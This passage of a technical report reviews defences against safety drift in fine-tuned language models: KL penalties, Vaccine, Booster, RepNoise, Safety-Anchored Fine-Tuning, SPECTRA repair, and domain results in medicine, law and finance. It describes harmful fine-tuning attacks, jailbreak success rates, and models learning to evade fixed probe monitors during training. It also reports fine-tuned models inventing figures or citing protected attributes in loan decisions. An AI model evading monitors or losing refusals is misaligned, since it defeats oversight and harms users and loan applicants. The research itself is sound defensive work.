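| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% | 11.3% |
| KL penalty | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% | 11.0% |
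| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

Vennemeyer and colleagues write that vulnerability grew much more slowly with the KL penalty than with SFT as training continued. Yet on GSM8K, the dataset they discuss most, the penalised model had the highest average attack success of the six models.

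The claim that vulnerability grows more slowly with the KL penalty than with SFT cannot hold on GSM8K for the five jailbreaks taken together. A higher average alone would not rule it out, because a method that starts high and stays there can have a higher average than one that starts low and climbs. But the paper also reports that all six objectives gave similar results after the smallest amounts of training. If the penalised model had then become vulnerable more slowly, its average would be lower than SFT's. It is 3 points higher, and the 95% intervals (7.3 to 9.7% for SFT and 9.9 to 13.1% for the KL penalty) do not overlap. The claim may still hold for the one jailbreak that the authors discuss in most detail.

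The experiment is also a weak test of the penalty, because the coefficient was only 0.001. According to the resting points calculated earlier, a reverse KL penalty that small hardly restrains a model, although Riemer and colleagues did see an effect at the same nominal value. The printed formula subtracts the KL term from the loss, which would reward divergence. This is probably a misprint, and the sign would make little difference with such a small coefficient. On the other three datasets, the penalised model did slightly better than SFT, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Such a weak penalty probably had no consistent effect on jailbreaks.

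Another possible explanation for ORPO's lead is its training data. The researchers included unsafe answers among the rejected ones for DPO and ORPO, which added safety information that was missing from training with SFT and the KL penalty. The model trained with ORPO also learned less, reaching 60.0% accuracy with 8.7% attack success after 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, compared with 73.5% and 9.3% for inoculation prompting.

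The KL penalty looked better on a different measure, how often models agreed with statements typical of manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic people. After long training, models tuned with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting agreed with these statements more often. Models tuned with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no statistically significant change, though this does not establish that they stayed the same.

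Even a strong KL penalty would not help against jailbreaks that already work on the reference model. Making a model more resistant than the original requires another training signal. RAISED used the model's own behaviour on the same task without the attack. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that detect harmful content in a model's activations. One loss pushes the activations towards what the probes classify as harmless, while a forward KL penalty on ordinary conversations protects general ability. The models learned to evade fixed probes, so the researchers kept updating the probes during training. The resulting models resisted hostile prompts better than the originals, although their training had included no attacks. They rarely refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken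 fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". A test that counts only refusals would miss safe answers like this.

### Training against the worst case

Robust training tries to prepare a model for disturbances that it has not yet met. Each training step has two parts. An inner step searches for the small perturbation that does the most damage, and an outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that damage:

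min over weights w of [ max over perturbations ε, with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of loss(w, ε) ].

The perturbation ε usually changes numbers inside the network, such as the vectors that represent a prompt's words, and ρ limits the size of ε.

The inner search is cheaper than it looks. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers being perturbed. A small perturbation raises the loss by about ε·g, so the worst one points straight along the gradient:

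ε = ρ g/‖g‖, which raises the loss by about ρ‖g‖.

If the gradient is g = (3, 4) and the perturbation's length is limited to ρ = 0.1, the worst perturbation is (0.06, 0.08), which raises the loss by 0.5. A perturbation of the same length at right angles to the gradient, (0.08, −0.06), does not change the loss. In 4,096 dimensions, a random perturbation is nearly at right angles to the gradient and typically changes the loss by about a sixty-fourth as much as the worst one. Robust training therefore searches for a harmful perturbation instead of adding random noise.

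*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to fine-tuning language models. The method searches for the small change to the word vectors that most alters the model's predictions, measured by forward plus reverse KL, and penalizes that alteration. A second penalty limits divergence from a running average of the model's recent versions. Both penalties compare the model with itself or its recent versions, so neither limits total drift from the original. The method was meant to improve accuracy when data is scarce. On a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, it raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%.

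### Vaccine

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) apply min-max training to hostile data in *Vaccine*. They consider a company that safety-trains a model and then fine-tunes it on customer uploads, which may include harmful examples. The company does not know in advance what customers will upload, so Vaccine changes only the safety training, which the company does once for all customers.

This stage trains the model on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Each training step makes two forward and backward passes. The first finds the perturbation of the attention layers' outputs that most raises the loss on the safe answers. The second applies this perturbation and computes the weight update. The model learns to give safe answers even when its internal features shift, as they would under later training on harmful data. The second pass doubles the training time.

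In the main test, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They compared Vaccine with EWC and with a KL penalty, both applied during the customer's fine-tuning. The first three columns give the share of harmful replies:

| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | Average task accuracy |
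|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.6% | 55.2% | 60.0% | 94.4% |
| Vaccine | 42.4% | 48.2% | 56.6% | 93.4% |
| EWC | 50.6% | 50.6% | 50.6% | 86.3% |
| KL penalty | 54.4% | 54.0% | 56.6% | 85.3% |

(The paper prints 59.08% as the KL penalty's average accuracy, but its five figures average 85.3%.)

The KL penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points and was no safer than SFT on average, but these results are poor evidence about how it would protect a model with good safeguards, because the starting models were already unsafe. Vaccine's own model gave harmful replies to 43.8% of requests before it saw any customer data, and EWC's constant rate of 50.6% suggests that the ordinary safety-trained model started at about that level. A penalty that holds a model close to such a reference cannot make it much safer.

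Vaccine's advantage over SFT was about 7 points with 10% harmful data and 3 points with 20%. A larger ρ gave more protection but lower accuracy. Random noise did much worse than the searched perturbation. One noise setting left 56.0% of replies harmful with 73.8% accuracy, while Vaccine at ρ = 2 left 49.0% harmful with 93.6% accuracy.

### Booster and RepNoise

Vaccine uses no examples of harmful answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, use them to rehearse the attack. Let f be the loss on safe answers and h the loss on harmful ones. The safety training then minimises

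f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α∇h/‖∇h‖) ].

The bracket measures how much one update of size α on harmful data would lower the harmful loss. For small α this is about α‖∇h‖, so Booster favors weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat and an attacker's first steps barely lower it. Each training step needs three gradient calculations, and safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) designed RepNoise, described in *Representation Noising*, to remove the harmful ability itself. They cite evidence that ordinary safety training leaves this ability in place and only bypasses it, much as Guo and colleagues propose. Their loss has three parts. One preserves performance on harmless text, another raises the loss on harmful answers, and the third pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise at every layer. If the activations carry no information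 about the harmful content, later training has less to recover.

Huang and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama-2-7B, again with film reviews as the customer's task. The figures are shares of harmful replies after fine-tuning:

| Customer's data | SFT | Vaccine | RepNoise | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, none harmful | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 examples, 5% harmful | 21.9% | 12.1% | 20.7% | 4.8% |
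| 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | 33.7% | 28.3% | 32.1% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 examples, 20% harmful | 61.7% | 55.2% | 55.5% | 25.5% |
| 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | 75.3% | 73.8% | 73.1% | 50.9% |

Booster gave by far the best protection without reducing task accuracy, but the protection weakened as the number of harmful examples increased. This is to be expected, because Booster simulates only one harmful update, while fine-tuning made 5,000 (twenty passes over 2,500 examples in batches of ten). Booster offered no benefit on clean data, because the film reviews did almost no damage even without it.

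Booster also needs careful tuning. The share of harmful replies was 5.2% with λ = 20, 23.4% with λ = 50 and 77.2% with λ = 100, which is worse than no defence. Fifty harmful examples were enough for the rehearsal, but the defence failed with 20.

Rosati and colleagues report a very different result for RepNoise. They trained the released Llama-2-7B-Chat on up to 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. In the harshest setting, a classifier's average harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.73 without a defence, to between 0.73 and 0.76 with Vaccine, and only to 0.12 with RepNoise. Extra safety training before the attack made no difference. The two groups began from different models, and Huang and colleagues trained only LoRA adapters, which may not be enough to erase information from every layer. Each group found that its own method worked best, so an independent comparison would be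 stronger evidence than either result.

In a small study, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-7B safety training with Vaccine, Booster or both, then fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples. Refusals fell from 100% to 30% with Vaccine, 50% with Booster and 20% with the combination. A second run of the combination gave 40%. Each model was tested on only ten prompts, so the 95% intervals are wide (6 to 51% for the 20% result and 24 to 76% for the 50% result), and the results are too imprecise to rank the methods. The study also had no undefended model for comparison.

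Most of these studies also took the harmful examples for both the defence and the attack from the same dataset, BeaverTails. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that nobody has systematically tested Booster against other kinds of harmful data. Huang and colleagues note that later work found cases where RepNoise and a similar method fail.

### When the training data is harmless

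Most developers have no hostile customers and simply want harmless fine-tuning to leave refusals alone. A robust-training method can make matters worse for them, according to *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. It reports the following attack success rates after fine-tuning on benign data, against 4.5% for the original model:

| Method | Medical data | Finance data |
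|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning | 4.0% | 2.0% |

According to the authors, Vaccine perturbs the model along the gradient of the task loss, which pushes its internal features towards harmful behaviour when the data contains no harmful examples. SAP relies on a probe that detects harmful content. The probe never responds to harmless data, so SAP's perturbations point in arbitrary directions.

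The account of Vaccine is plausible, and the effect of training on refusals may help to explain it. On medical questions, the perturbation that most raises the task loss is one that stops the model from answering, such as a shift towards refusal. Training against this perturbation teaches the model to answer even when its internal features lean towards refusing, so it could well comply with harmful requests too.

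Huang, Hu and Liu, however, designed Vaccine to perturb the model during safety training, where the loss measures how well it gives safe answers. They then fine-tune on the customer's data in the ordinary way. Used like this, Vaccine did not increase harmful replies after clean fine-tuning in either of the two studies above. The 99% is best read as a warning against applying the same calculation to an ordinary task, where the "worst" perturbation is the one worst for the task.

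Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning changes what the inner step looks for. It searches, over several small steps, for the perturbation that maximises the KL divergence between the model in training and a frozen copy of the original. The outer step then reduces that divergence while learning the task. This needs no harmful examples, because the reference model shows what the behaviour should be. In outline, the loss is

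task loss + λ × (largest KL within the permitted perturbation) + γ × (drift in selected layers).

The last term penalises changes to internal features in the layers that drifted most in ordinary fine-tuning. These were the final layers for code and finance and somewhat earlier ones for medicine, and most of the change came within the first 50 to 250 steps. Yet the features remained very similar overall, with an average similarity above 0.988, where 1 means identical. The paper concludes that the failure is mainly in the model's output, not in its understanding of the request, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that refusals fail late in the network.

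The new method's results are impressive, and on code it also raised the share of problems solved from 72% to 78%, with 2.5% attack success. But the authors tested their own method and chose the settings for its rivals. The table's figures combine the worst-case search with the penalty on selected layers, and none of the rival methods is an ordinary KL penalty, so the figures do not show how much the search adds to the simpler methods in this report. On finance data, the 2% attack success rate is lower than the original model's 4.5%. If the test had 200 prompts, as the rounding of the figures suggests, that gap could be due to chance, but if the fall is real, the model may also refuse more harmless requests.

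Seth and colleagues attribute high refusal rates to "SafeGrad/Vaccine" in their text, but the rates come from their SafeGrad column. SafeGrad and Vaccine are separate methods from separate papers, so these rates are not evidence that Vaccine is safe to use on harmless data.

All of these methods train against small perturbations inside the network. A jailbreak changes the prompt, which may move the activations much further than ρ allows, so a developer who has used robust training still needs to test the finished model on jailbreaks.

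### Trainers who drop the constraint

KL penalties, replay, EWC, constraints on internal features and Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning are all part of the training program, so they have an effect only if the trainer keeps them in.

In a fine-tuning service, the provider runs the training and customers supply only data, so customers can't remove the penalty. It may still be too weak to counter harmful examples, as the ordinary KL penalty was in Wang and colleagues' tests of PACT. The provider therefore also has to screen the data and test each model before the customer can use it.

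Someone who downloads the weights can train them with any loss, and Rosati and colleagues assume that the original developer can't intervene after the download. Any protection must therefore already be in the weights, and Vaccine, Booster and RepNoise try to put it there. Rosati and colleagues consider a defence successful if harmful training takes more steps than an attacker is able to run. They also require that the model keep its general abilities, resist kinds of harmful data not used in building the defence, and remain easy to train on harmless tasks.

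It is hard to resist harmful training while allowing harmless training, because harmless training can also remove refusals, as Guo and colleagues found. A defence that protects only refusals would therefore have to block some of the training it is supposed to allow. RepNoise avoids this conflict in principle because it removes the harmful ability, and a model without that ability does little harm by agreeing to a harmful request. But a determined trainer with enough data can teach the model that ability again.

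The evidence so far suggests that these defences delay the effects of harmful training. With Booster, the share of harmful replies rose from 8% to 51% when the fine-tuning dataset grew from 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, to 2,500 examples, 250 of them harmful. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can measure this delay by recording how much harmful training the model withstands. The developer should then base the decision to publish on what the model could do without its refusals.

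## Results in medicine, law and finance

Most of the experiments so far trained models on arithmetic, code or everyday instructions. Companies also fine-tune models on medical, legal and financial text, where drift can harm people who never use the model, such as loan applicants.

The widest evidence comes from Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*. They tested 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and open models fine-tuned under controlled conditions alongside their originals. They used general safety tests and tests written for particular fields. Harmless fine-tuning caused large, often contradictory changes, with models frequently improving on some tests while getting worse on others.

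Chance alone would make an unchanged model score slightly higher on some tests and slightly lower on others, but it is unlikely to produce changes as large as these. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that two tests can give conflicting results on whether a fine-tuned model is safer than the original, which is the comparison a developer needs. Safety assessments typically cover only the original model, on the assumption that fine-tuning will preserve its behaviour, but Khan and colleagues' results contradict that assumption.

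Medical models also differ from one another in safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares several with general-purpose counterparts. UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and MedGemma's result depended on the model's size. Overall, medical training did not significantly improve safety. The paper suggests that training on clinical questions rewards a model for complying, which may make it less likely to refuse.

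### Small models in three fields

Paramkusham used the same design in all three fields to test three small chat models (TinyLlama 1B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B). The healthcare data came from medical exam questions and questions about research abstracts, the legal data from court rulings and contracts, and the finance data from general financial questions and sentences labelled by sentiment. Paramkusham trained each model on clean and deliberately misleading versions of the data, using four training methods and three random seeds, for a total of 216 runs.

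The first measure was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of probability that a model gives to true answers. Paramkusham calls this factual calibration, although it doesn't test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The second measure was the share of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench that the model did not refuse, counted by phrase matching after the apostrophe error described earlier had been fixed. With ordinary LoRA training on clean data, the results were:

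| Model | Field | TruthfulQA, before → after | Requests not refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Healthcare | 53.1% → 46.2% | 1.5% → 11.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Law | 53.1% → 52.3% | 1.5% → 2.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Finance | 53.1% → 47.5% | 1.5% → 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Healthcare | 43.4% → 40.8% | 8.5% → 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Law | 43.4% → 45.6% | 8.5% → 10.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Finance | 43.4% → 45.6% | 8.5% → 11.2% |
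| TinyLlama 1B | Healthcare | 37.4% → 36.7% | 100% → 97.0% |
| TinyLlama 1B | Law | 37.4% → 37.0% | 100% → 99.8% |
| TinyLlama 1B | Finance | 37.4% → 35.5% | 100% → 99.8% |

The largest losses were in truthfulness, but they varied by model. Finance training lowered Gemma's truthfulness score by 5.6 points and raised Llama's by about 2. TinyLlama refused no prompts before training, so its refusal rate could not fall.

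After healthcare training, Gemma failed to refuse about 24 of the 200 requests, compared with 3 before. Paramkusham describes the loss of refusals as modest, and failures to refuse rose by an average of only 3.3 points for Gemma and Llama. But the change in Gemma is large for a developer who chose it because it almost always refused.

The true effect may also be larger. Paramkusham trained the models with the Alpaca prompt template but tested them with each model's own chat format. Dubiński and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model can behave well on standard questions and badly on prompts that resemble its training data. A test in the training format would have shown whether that happened here.

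The legal results conflict with those of Seth and colleagues, whose Llama models' refusal rates fell by 28 and 36 points after legal training. One possible reason is that Paramkusham's software limited each example to 512 tokens. Legal texts are often much longer, so the limit may have cut the answers from many examples and trained the model to continue contracts instead. The two studies also used different legal data, models and scoring methods. The table therefore does not show that legal training is harmless.

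In the misleading version of the data, 60% of the examples contained a plausible but false or distracting statement, and some also contained a contradiction or a wrong label. The misleading content changed TruthfulQA scores by at most 1 point and refusal rates by at most 5 points, in no consistent direction. Most of the answers were still correct, so the result is weak evidence about training on harmful answers.

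### Why the safety methods failed

Paramkusham tried three ways of keeping refusals: DPO on preference pairs, replay of safety data, and merging the new adapter with a separately trained safety adapter. None of them reduced the average share of requests not refused by Gemma and Llama. The changes below are relative to ordinary LoRA training, averaged over both models, all three fields and both versions of the data:

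| Method | Requests not refused | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Safety replay | +9.6 points | −0.5 points |
| Merging, corrected | +1.3 points | −1.9 points |
| Merging, first version | +9.1 points | −0.1 points |

DPO had no effect because the model learned almost nothing from it. The loss stayed near −ln σ(0) = ln 2, or 0.693, throughout training, which is its value when a model has not learned to favour either answer in a pair. The model ranked the preferred answer higher only 51.5% of the time. These runs used 5,000 pairs, a single pass and a low learning rate, so they do not show what DPO could do with better settings.

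Replay failed at least partly because of its data. The "safety" examples were preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations, and most of those answers are helpful replies, not refusals. With an adapter trained only on these answers, the share of requests that Gemma did not refuse rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. This kind of replay trains a model to comply, unlike the replay of actual refusals that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested.

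The replay runs differed from ordinary training in other ways too. They used more than four times as much new data for law and finance. That can't explain the worst result, a rise of 44.7 points for Gemma in healthcare, because both methods used the same 9,502 healthcare examples. But the replay runs had smaller batches and extra examples, so they made nearly three times as many updates at the same learning rate. Results also varied widely between seeds, so a single run could have been misleading. After finance training with replay, Gemma failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of requests in three runs that differed only in seed.

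The two merging results differ because of a mistake in the first version. To add a safety adapter at strength λ to a domain adapter, the software should add their BA products:

B_d A_d + λ B_s A_s.

The first version added the separate matrices instead, which gives

(B_d + λB_s)(A_d + λA_s) = B_d A_d + λ² B_s A_s + λ(B_d A_s + B_s A_d).

At λ = 0.5, the safety adapter then has a quarter of its full strength instead of half, and the last two terms combine matrices that nobody trained together. The first version also left out some layers that the safety adapter had changed. Correcting the merge nearly eliminated the rise in requests not refused but lowered Gemma's truthfulness by a further 3.8 points.

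### A clinical assistant

Seth and colleagues describe two fine-tuned models in more detail. The first is a clinical assistant, made by training Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. They then tried three quick repairs to the finished weights, each with its strength tuned separately. Task arithmetic and SafeMerge appeared earlier, and RESTA also adds a safety vector to the weights:

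| Model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical exam (MedMCQA) | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | |
| Task arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

The fine-tuned model had started to answer questions it used to refuse, such as how to synthesise illegal drugs. Its medical score barely changed, so a hospital that tested only medical knowledge would not have noticed.

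SafeMerge recovered 14.5 of the 29.5 points lost on HarmBench without lowering the exam score. RESTA lowered the exam score by 4 points, and its changes in refusals were small enough to be due to chance. Judging by the percentages, each refusal test appears to have used about 200 prompts. The full-strength task arithmetic mentioned earlier, which left the model refusing only 13.5% of requests, also lowered its exam score to 20.7%. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so the repair probably broke the model generally as well as making it more compliant.

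Seth and colleagues also tried 18 individual prompts. One asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record. The fine-tuned model repeated a stock sentence about regulations and neither helped nor refused. The repaired model refused clearly, although other prompts in the set showed less improvement. A phrase-matching test would probably count the repeated sentence as a successful attack, and a judge looking for harmful content would call it safe, so the hospital couldn't tell from either score that its assistant keeps repeating itself.

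### A credit-risk assistant

The second model advises on loans. Seth and colleagues trained it on 1,035 loan decisions and tested it on general harmful requests and on prompts designed to make it break fair-lending rules. They also counted how often it justified a decision by a protected attribute, such as the applicant's sex or religion:

| Model | General refusals | Fair-lending refusals | Answers citing a protected attribute | Decision quality |
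|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| Repaired | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| Repaired and steered | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

Refusals in the second column were already rare before fine-tuning, though the paper describes the change as a collapse. It doesn't give the number of fair-lending prompts, but 24 is the smallest number that fits all the percentages in the second and third columns. If there were 24, the original model refused two and the fine-tuned model refused none. A difference at least that large would arise about half the time even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. With no refusals in 24 prompts, the Wilson interval for the true refusal rate extends to 14%, which is higher than the original 8.3%.

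The third column is better evidence of drift. Answers citing a protected attribute rose from 16 to 23 out of 24, and a rise that large would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The measure is also more useful, because a model can respond properly to a fair-lending prompt by assessing the loan and ignoring the applicant's religion. If none of the refusals cited a protected attribute, the original model responded this way to six prompts and the fine-tuned model to one.

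The general test would not have detected the problem. A 4-point drop on about 200 prompts could be due to chance, and after repair and steering the model refused more harmful requests than the original did. However, it still cited protected attributes in 20 of its 24 answers.

Seth and colleagues' diagnosis had pointed to the later layers, but strong steering there made the model much less useful, and a gentler change to early layers worked better. In the fair-lending test, steering produced only one more refusal and two fewer answers citing a protected attribute, so the improvement may not be real.

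The original model already cited a protected attribute in two-thirds of its answers. A drift constraint, such as a KL penalty or replay of the model's own answers, would have preserved this behavior and left the fine-tuned model unfit for lending. The developer needs corrected answers to fair-lending prompts and a limit on how often answers cite a protected attribute, set independently of the original model's rate.

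### Invented figures in financial summaries

Some financial errors are unrelated to harmful requests. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) asked models to summarise 240 financial texts, including 80 excerpts from real annual reports, and counted the summaries that contained invented figures. Of the summaries from their starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, 5.4% contained an invented amount of money.

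One version learned financial style and vocabulary from 1,000 synthetic examples based on public reports. Another also trained on 500 financial questions and 2,000 calculation exercises. A third used 3,500 examples of style alone, to separate the effect of the calculations from that of more data. The last three columns give the share of summaries with each kind of error:

| Training data | Examples | Invented amounts of money | Other invented numbers | Vague claims without support |
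|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 1,000 | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Style | 3,500 | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Style, questions and calculations | 3,500 | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

(The abstract gives 98% where the text and table give 90.8%.)

The fine-tuned models did worst on texts that contained no absolute quantities, inventing an amount of money in 90 to 100% of summaries, compared with 0.8% for the original model. Some phrases, such as "USD 3.3 billion", appeared in up to half of a model's summaries of unrelated texts. The models seem to have learned to include a revenue figure in financial summaries, whether or not the source contained one.

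Li and Liu conclude that calculation exercises make the problem worse, but this is less certain than the effect of style training. The model trained on 3,500 style examples often got stuck repeating a sentence, which left less room for invented figures. If this lowered its result of 64.6%, the 26.2-point gap between it and the calculation model is too large, contrary to Li and Liu's claim that the repetition does not affect the comparison. The other available comparison, between 82.5% and 90.8%, mixes the effect of calculations with that of 2,500 extra examples.

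The calculation model got better at arithmetic, so the model that invented the most figures would have done best on a test of financial calculation. A refusal test wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since nobody asked for anything harmful. Developers can check for invented figures by having the model summarise texts with all amounts removed, then searching the summaries for currency figures. They can also search the training data for answers with figures that don't appear in the source text. The original model almost never invented amounts when summarising texts without them, so its summaries would make good anchor examples for a KL penalty or replay, though Li and Liu didn't test either method.

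Calculation data can also cost a model its older skills, as in the FinQA experiment described earlier.

### Personal data in the training set

Medical, legal and financial records usually contain names, addresses and account details. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines whether such details affect drift, using 5,000 pairs of real customer-support messages about bookings. The researchers trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on the messages with personal data, without it, and with it but with the speakers' roles swapped.

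Fine-tuning on booking messages made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench, and their average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to below 10%. The damage was worst when the data included personal details. Removing those details is therefore worthwhile for safety as well as privacy, although it does not prevent drift by itself. The size of the effect in medicine and law is unknown, because patient records and legal files differ from booking messages.

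### Restoring refusals without retraining

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repair medical, legal and financial versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and medical and financial versions of Gemma-2-9B. Their method, SPECTRA, uses the original model's refusal direction.

The software first runs harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and records the outputs of a weight matrix W. It finds the few directions in which those outputs are largest and builds a matrix Π that keeps only the part of an output lying in them. It then changes the weights to

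W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W.

For an input whose original output was h = Wx, the new output is

h′ = h + α (rᵀΠh) r.

If r has length 10 and lies entirely within the directions kept by Π, and α is 0.015, the output's component along r is multiplied by 1 + 0.015 × 10² = 2.5. A component of 2 becomes 5, and a component of −2 becomes −5. The repair amplifies any refusal signal the fine-tuned model still produces, but it can't restore one that has vanished. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests.

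Chhabra and colleagues argue that Π has almost no effect on harmless requests, because their outputs lie mostly outside the directions it keeps. This is open to doubt, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that activations from harmful and mathematical prompts vary along much the same directions. The sign of the component along r may do more to protect harmless requests, because a negative component moves further away from refusal.

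To choose the direction and layer, the researchers tried several combinations on the medical Llama model, without the restriction Π. The table gives attack success for plain requests, for altered sampling settings without the usual chat format, and for GCG, an automatic search for text that makes a model comply:

| Refusal direction taken from | Layer changed | Plain requests | Altered sampling | GCG |
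|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | 0% | 18.4% | 31% |
| Original model | The fine-tuned model's refusal layer | 0% | 10.8% | 4% |
| Original model | The original's refusal layer | 1.0% | 11.6% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned model | The fine-tuned model's refusal layer | 0% | 16.4% | 25% |

The best combination used the original model's direction at the layer where refusal had moved during fine-tuning, so developers should keep the original weights even after deployment. The unrepaired medical model refused all 100 plain requests, but 31% of GCG attacks succeeded against it, so a test with plain requests alone would have missed the weakness. This comparison leaves out the original chat model, so it doesn't show how much of the weakness came from medical training.

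Chhabra and colleagues report that, across their wider tests, SPECTRA considerably improved refusals, preserved knowledge of the field, and left refusals of harmless requests almost unchanged.

### What general safety tests miss

General safety tests mostly contain requests that any chatbot should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In medicine, they miss requests that sound professional, like the nurse's question about the dispensing cabinet, and bad advice in answer to innocent questions. Paramkusham cites MedSafetyBench, a test based on medical ethics, which public medical models often failed.

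In law, a serious risk is that a model will invent a precedent. Paramkusham also cites work by Dahl and colleagues in which general-purpose models gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of checkable questions about US case law. Neither TruthfulQA nor HarmBench tests this, so Paramkusham's legal results could look reassuring even if the models had become worse at citing cases. Tests for finance need to cover discrimination and invented figures, both of which the studies above found in models trained on ordinary business data.

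Ready-made tests for law and finance are scarce, so Chhabra and colleagues had to build their own. They asked an AI model for 2,000 candidate prompts in each field and selected 201 for law and 142 for finance by hand. Sets of this size can reveal a large loss, but they are too small to show that nothing has changed. By the earlier calculation, a developer would need about 340 prompts for a good chance of passing an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. With 24 prompts, even two models with identical scores could be declared equivalent only with a margin of about 11 points, if the verdict changed on 10% of prompts.

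### Measuring drift and preventing it

Khan and colleagues, Li and Liu, the study of medical models for robots and the study of personal data measured drift without trying to prevent it. Chhabra and colleagues repaired finished models, as did Seth and colleagues in their two cases. Of these studies, only Paramkusham's set out to test preventive training in all three fields, and it used replay data that encouraged compliance. None of the studies applied a KL penalty to anchor prompts from the fields they studied.

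The earlier experiments with Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning on medical and finance data, and with SafeAnchor on medicine, law and code, provide better evidence for constraints. Both measured general safety, so neither shows whether the model would still assess loan applicants fairly or avoid inventing legal precedents.

Zhu and colleagues' medical results suggest that a constraint may also reduce learning more in these fields than in mathematics. A hospital would have to weigh the lost learning against the refusals the constraint preserved, which Zhu and colleagues did not measure.

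## Approving an updated model under medical and financial rules

A developer who is satisfied with an updated medical model may still need a regulator's permission to release it. A bank usually needs no permission, but examiners can later ask how it tested the change. Regulators in the US, the EU and the UK all revised their rules in 2025 or 2026, so older summaries are often out of date.

### Change plans for medical devices

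The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, unless an exemption applies. A manufacturer can bring a device to market by showing that it is equivalent to one already sold (the 510(k) route), asking the FDA to classify a new kind of lower-risk device (De Novo), or obtaining full premarket approval for a high-risk device. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires another submission, which is a heavy burden for a maker that wants to retrain its model every few months.

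A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise such changes in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August to replace a version from December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and the plan has three parts:

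- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

Brown and Szewczyk (2025) add in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer should assess the planned changes individually and together. Assessing them together matters for language models because small changes can accumulate over several updates.

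Under the December 2024 version, which Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024) reproduces, test data had to be independent of the training data and should generally have come from different sites. Plans could cover both manual and automatic updates. If another manufacturer used an updated device as the comparison for a 510(k) application, it had to compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorised, not the latest one. This fixed reference stops equivalence from being stretched a little further with each update.

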